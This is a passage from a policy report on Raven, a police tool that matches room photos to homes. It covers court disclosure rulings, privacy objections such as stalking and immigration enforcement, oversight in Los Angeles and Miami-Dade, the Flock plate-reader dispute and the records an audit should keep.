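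Other courts have been more willing to order disclosure. In 2023, a New Jersey appeals court ruled that the defence should get details of a face recognition search, the law firm Paul, Weiss notes. In August 2025, a Maryland appeals court ruled for a defendant whose prosecutors had failed to disclose their use of the technology in time, according to the Public Justice Center's *Failing to disclose use of facial recognition technology in criminal cases* (2025).

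*Suspecting with Data* (Fan, 2025) argues that lawyers have focused too much on whether such methods are searches and too little on rules of evidence that could reduce mistaken arrests. This seems right for Raven. A court could let police run a photo without a warrant but still require them to disclose the other candidate homes, which might protect someone whose flat was wrongly identified more than a warrant requirement would.

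Disclosure works only if the records still exist. Graylark deletes photos from quick searches after seven days, and a defence lawyer may not learn about a search until months later. Police would need to save the exact image they uploaded, including any cropping, and the full list of results. Running the photo again might not reproduce that list, because Graylark may have updated the software or added more homes.

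## Privacy objections, replies and local oversight

Courts may take years to decide whether police need a warrant to run a photo through a tool like Raven. Until they do, local rules will largely determine how officers use it. Few people have publicly criticised Raven by name, but critics of similar police tools have raised many of the same objections.

### Stalking and leaked access

Heinen himself named stalking as the main risk of indoor search, and 404 Media listed stalkers among those who could use GeoSpy or, in some cases, were already using it. Selling only to verified agencies and investigative teams removes the easiest way for a stalker to get access. No one is publicly known to have used Raven's room matching to find a victim.

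Vetting an agency does little to stop an officer with a valid account from using Raven to stalk a former partner. Courthouse News reported that members of the Los Angeles Police Department used Clearview AI's face recognition software more than 400 times without authorisation. The LAPD barred such software only after BuzzFeed News uncovered this use. Those officers weren't necessarily stalking anyone, but their department didn't control who was searching.

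Partner companies can also widen access. 404 Media reported that Maltego, a program for investigators, added GeoSpy searches in January 2025. It is unclear whether that connection still exists. If it does, weak checks at Maltego could let in users whom Graylark would reject.

Detectives outside Miami-Dade's Cyber Crimes Bureau have to ask the bureau to run a search. This is a better safeguard than vetting alone, because an officer with a private motive would have to explain the request to a colleague.

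### Immigration enforcement

A second concern arose from Heinen's Los Angeles video about sanctuary cities, which 404 Media described as showing how police could use the tool in relation to undocumented immigrants. Kamath and colleagues had already warned of this use of hotel-matching software, but no named critic seems to have raised this objection to Raven itself.

The reply in Los Angeles is that the law already forbids LAPD detectives from running Raven searches for immigration agents. Ordinance 188441, which the mayor signed in December 2024, bans the use of city resources, staff, property or data to support federal immigration enforcement, and this covers such searches without naming Raven. The mayor has also ordered monthly reports on the department's dealings with immigration agents. The LA Local (2026) reported that the LAPD documented four immigration-related incidents in May 2026,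 including one in which federal officials gave advance notice of an operation.

Some people do not trust the department to follow the ordinance. Stop LAPD Spying Coalition (2025), a campaign group, wrote urgently to the city's Police Commission about the LAPD's account of how it works with immigration agents. The ordinance binds only the city, so a federal agency could buy Raven for itself. The Miami-Dade sheriff has no similar restriction because Florida has banned local sanctuary policies since 2019.

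### Residents who never agreed

No named critic appears to have objected to Raven on behalf of people whose rooms are in old listing photos. That objection would apply to far more people than the others, because it doesn't depend on anyone misusing the tool. The homeowners who have fought to remove such photos were complaining about property websites, not police searches.

Graylark could answer that owners and landlords chose to publish the photos and that a picture of an empty kitchen identifies nobody. That is a fair reply to a seller who wanted the photos to be widely seen, but a poor one to a tenant who moved in later and had no say in their publication.

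Graylark could let residents opt out of Raven entirely, but an abuser could then opt out before police had any reason to search for the room. It could instead exclude opted-out homes from ordinary searches and include them only when someone's life or safety is at risk. That would protect most residents most of the time, if police describe emergencies honestly.

### From child abuse to lesser crimes

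Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation comes closest to objecting that police will use the tool too widely. In January 2025 he told 404 Media that offering GeoSpy to police at scale "could present a serious threat to the public", but he distinguished this from using it on a photo that was evidence in a serious crime.

The tool is easiest to defend in child abuse cases. If police find an image of a child in a bedroom, with no metadata, no view outside and no recognisable adult, the room may be the only clue to where the child is. The child may also have no way to call for help. Checking five wrong addresses to find the right one could well be justified. Miami-Dade bought GeoSpy for cases like this.

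The same argument doesn't work for a stolen bicycle, because the public gains much less while a family whose home police visit by mistake suffers just as much. Rules that allow police to use matches only as leads prevent some wrongful arrests and searches if officers follow them, but they don't limit the kinds of case in which police look for someone's home.

Los Angeles's licence-plate readers show how a tool can spread without anyone making one big decision. According to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026), the LAPD signed a ten-year contract with Axon for body cameras and Tasers in 2016, extended its arrangements with Axon to plate reading in 2022, and activated the feature in the dashboard cameras of about 1,500 police cars in 2023. The department's policy now allows officers to use plate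 data in non-criminal, administrative and civil investigations, and for "situational awareness".

Raven's use could spread in much the same way, since Graylark has already added vehicle identification to a product that police bought to locate photos. A city might reasonably decide that burglary is serious enough to justify using Raven, but it should decide this in public and list the permitted offences, rather than learn from search logs that police are already using it for burglaries.

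### Secrecy

Hamid Khan of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition has objected to secrecy about police technology in general. In 2022 he criticised the LAPD for failing to disclose its long use of face recognition, according to GovTech's *Commission Sets New Rules for LAPD Use of Technology*. The Los Angeles Times had found that officers used it 32,000 times over the years, despite the department's denials. On 6 May 2026 the coalition sued the LAPD for records about one supplier of licence plate technology, Knock LA reported.

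Police can reply that suspects learn from publicity what to crop out of their photos. This is a good reason to keep the details of an open case private, but not to withhold the number of searches, the offences for which police may use Raven, or the share of addresses that turned out to be wrong.

### Who sets the rules in Los Angeles

The LAPD answers to a Police Commission of five civilians appointed by the mayor. The elected City Council has no direct authority over the department (Stoltze, 2026).

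The Commission's main rule on new tools is in LAPD's *Acquisition and Annual Reporting of Certain Information Systems and Technologies* (2022). It applies to software that "aggregates publicly available information which can reveal considerable personal information about individuals", and to software that can access non-public places or information. Officers may not buy or use such software until the Commission, in open session, has approved the tool, a policy for its use and a training plan. The department must then report every year on how often officers used the tool, how well it worked, what it cost and whether they followed the policy.

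Raven almost certainly fits this definition, because it combines many photos that were once public and can produce a person's home address. The rule is about what the information can reveal, which counts against the argument the LAPD might make that the photos show rooms, not individuals. The request form that officers must fill in also has a box for "geolocation tracking". The rule sets no minimum price and covers use as well as purchase, so it would apply to a single $5,000 licence or a free trial.

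The rule was two years old when a Robbery-Homicide official asked Graylark for a licence. It is unclear whether the LAPD ever took GeoSpy or Raven to the Commission. If officers were using either tool, the annual technology reports should list it.

Several other rules sound relevant but cover only other technologies.

| Rule | Would it cover Raven? |
|---|---|
| LAPD technology rule, 2022 | Almost certainly |
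| Ordinance 188441 on immigration | Yes, if the search supports immigration enforcement |
| LAPD face recognition rules, 2021 | No, they concern faces |
| LAPD plate-reader policy and state law SB 34 | No, they concern number plates |
| State law AB 481 | No, it concerns military equipment |

The face recognition rules allow trained officers to use only one system, run by the county sheriff, that searches only mug shots. Those rules would therefore stop a detective from using Clearview to identify the person in a selfie, but not from using Raven to find out where that person lives. The Los Angeles Police Commission (2023) reports to the council on equipment under AB 481, but that law is about things like armoured vehicles and munitions.

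Khan argued in 2022 that rules like the Commission's had made police surveillance look legitimate without stopping abuse. Michel Moore, then the police chief, replied that the safeguards were among the strongest in the country. Both may be right, because a strong rule achieves little if nobody checks whether the department follows it.

### The attempt to give the council more power

In March 2026 a city commission on charter reform recommended letting the council pass ordinances on police policy. The Police Commission would have had 60 days to veto each ordinance before it became law. Los Angeles Council District 13's *Who Controls LAPD?* (2026) argued that elected representatives should make these decisions, not an unelected panel. The case for the panel is that it can hear detailed evidence about one department and has less reason to fear the next election.

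The council first voted 10–5 to put the change to voters, then sent it back to a committee on 30 June by 8–6, according to Los Angeles Council District 13's *No LAPD Reform, expanded City Council, or significant charter changes* (2026). The district's office, which had promoted the measure and so was not a neutral source, blamed a campaign by the police union. The question didn't appear on the November ballot, and the next opportunity is in 2028.

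### The Flock dispute

A 2026 dispute over Flock Safety tested this system. Flock's cameras photograph passing cars and turn their number plates into searchable records. The LAPD had access to 138 of the cameras.

Scrutiny of the LAPD's relationship with Flock Safety began when news reports said that federal agents had repeatedly used Flock data in their deportation campaign. Police commissioner Jeff Skobin asked why the LAPD was "so confident" that federal agents weren't getting its data, and Chief Jim McDonnell said he had ordered an internal audit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD's relationship with Flock Safety under scrutiny from oversight body*. On 29 May, Los Angeles City Council member Ysabel Jurado proposed a motion against any new agreement. The motion could only "request" that the Police Commission refrain from one because the council's powers are limited.

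Accounts differ on when the existing agreement ended. The Inspector General, whose report includes a copy, says the LAPD signed it on 11 June 2023 for three years, so it ended in June 2026. Jurado's motion gives the signing date as 23 July 2023. ABC7 Los Angeles' *LAPD ending agreement with surveillance company Flock Safety* (2026), published on 10 July, said the agreement would expire the next day. The Inspector General's date is the most reliable because it comes from the agreement itself. The Inspector General's report, dated 10 July, still describes the LAPD as having access to Flock's cameras, so the department seems to have kept using some of them for about a month after the agreement ended.

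Reports also disagree on the day of the announcement. *LA Police Commission OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks* (2026) gives it as Saturday 11 July, but it must have been Friday, because ABC7 had the news that day and Flock complained of "Friday's disappointing pause", as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *LAPD was one of Flock Safety's biggest government customers*.

At first the LAPD appeared to be leaving Flock. On 14 July it told the Commission that it was negotiating a new agreement under which it would own all the data and Flock could not share it or use it to train AI. The Commission approved a suspension the same day. It also voted to require public input and its own approval for any new plate-reader contract, according to Los Angeles Council District 13's *What the Flock is going on with Mass Surveillance in LA?* (2026).

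The department's chief information officer, Dean Gialamas, said concerns about privacy and data had caused the break. Grace Zhang of Stop LAPD Spying Coalition credited "the people". These explanations could both be true, since the lawsuit and protests may have made the department look harder at terms it had accepted for three years.

By September the LAPD had approval for a plate-reader pilot with Axon instead, according to *LAPD ALPR Pilot Approved as Axon Tech Deal Heads to City Council* (2026). Rainey (2026) reported in *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program* that the council voted 9–6 on 27 October to veto the pilot. The council needed ten votes to send the agreement back to the Commission, so the pilot went ahead.

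If the council tried to stop the LAPD from using Raven, it could easily end up in the same position. The Commission could stop the department with an ordinary vote, but only if it knew about the tool.

### What the Inspector General found

The Inspector General works for the Commission and can examine records that outsiders can't. The Inspector General found that officers searched Axon's plate data through Flock's software without a written agreement covering the arrangement, so Flock's own access to the data was unknown. The department's audit division had issued only one report on plate readers, in 2022. The department's technology bureau checked officers' search terms every month but kept no formal record of the checks.

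The bureau looked for searches containing "immigration" or "ICE" and found none. That is mildly reassuring, but an officer doing a favour for immigration agents could have typed something else.

The outcomes were also hard to count. In August and September 2025, alerts from the dashboard cameras led police to 337 stolen vehicles and resulted in 74 arrests. In another 161 alerts, officers confirmed that the plate matched, but the car was not stolen, sometimes because nobody had updated the record. Raven's room matches can likewise be correct but out of date.

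The Inspector General couldn't give complete results because of how the software recorded them. If an officer didn't choose an outcome, the software entered "no action taken". For 1,182 alerts, the recorded action didn't match what had happened, partly because several officers had logged the same stop.

### Who supervises the Miami-Dade sheriff

Miami-Dade has no direct equivalent of the Police Commission. Its sheriff is an elected official under Florida's constitution, and voters can replace the sheriff every four years. County commissioners approve the sheriff's budget, but state law lets the sheriff decide what equipment to buy. The county could question the $85,500 purchase, but it couldn't order the office to stop using GeoSpy.

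A 2024 state law also prevents cities and counties from running civilian boards that investigate complaints against officers. A sheriff may set up an advisory board to review policies, but the sheriff chooses its members.

The sheriff's office may have internal rules for approving new software, but no known public rule like the LAPD's applies to it. For now, residents depend mostly on public records requests and on judges who ask how police found an address.

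Other cities have gone further than either place. The San Diego Police Department's *2025 Annual Surveillance Report* quotes a city ordinance that covers "any software" that analyses visual or location information, which would clearly include Raven. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) lists yearly reviews of investigative software, including a program for searching phones. The commission can recommend that police stop using a tool.

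### What a useful audit would record

For each licence plate search, the LAPD must record the time, the user, the plate or other data searched for and the authorised purpose, and keep that record for five years. An audit of Raven would need all of these details and several more.

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| User, time, case number and suspected offence | Whether use has spread beyond serious crimes |
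| The exact photo and how police obtained it | Whether police needed a warrant to get it |
| Every home returned, in order, with the age of each reference photo | How strong the match was |
| Evidence found before officers acted | Whether they corroborated the lead |
| Result, including visits to wrong homes | How often the tool was wrong |
| Any other agency that asked for the search or received the result | Whether it helped immigration enforcement |

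Officers should choose the offence and the result from fixed lists. The plate-reader software let them type case details freely, which made misuse much harder to spot. Officers should also have to enter a result before closing a search, so that a blank isn't treated as "no action taken". An auditor would need to compare a sample of entries with the case files, because an officer who misuses the tool is unlikely to say so in the log.

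The Oakland Police Department's *2021 Surveillance Tech Annual Reports* (2022) had to cover more than search records, including complaints from the public and, unless the privacy commission waived the requirement, the race of each person subject to the technology. Reports on Raven could also usefully record whether each home was a house or a flat in a large block, to show whether tenants get more of the false matches.

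Keeping this log would also create a privacy risk, because it would contain pictures of people's bedrooms and, in some cases, images of abuse. The photos could stay in the case file, and the police could publish only totals. The LAPD's technology rule already limits the annual report to aggregate data, so publishing the totals needn't reveal anything about a current investigation.

The totals should include searches that returned nothing and addresses that officers ruled out without visiting, as well as searches that ended in an arrest.
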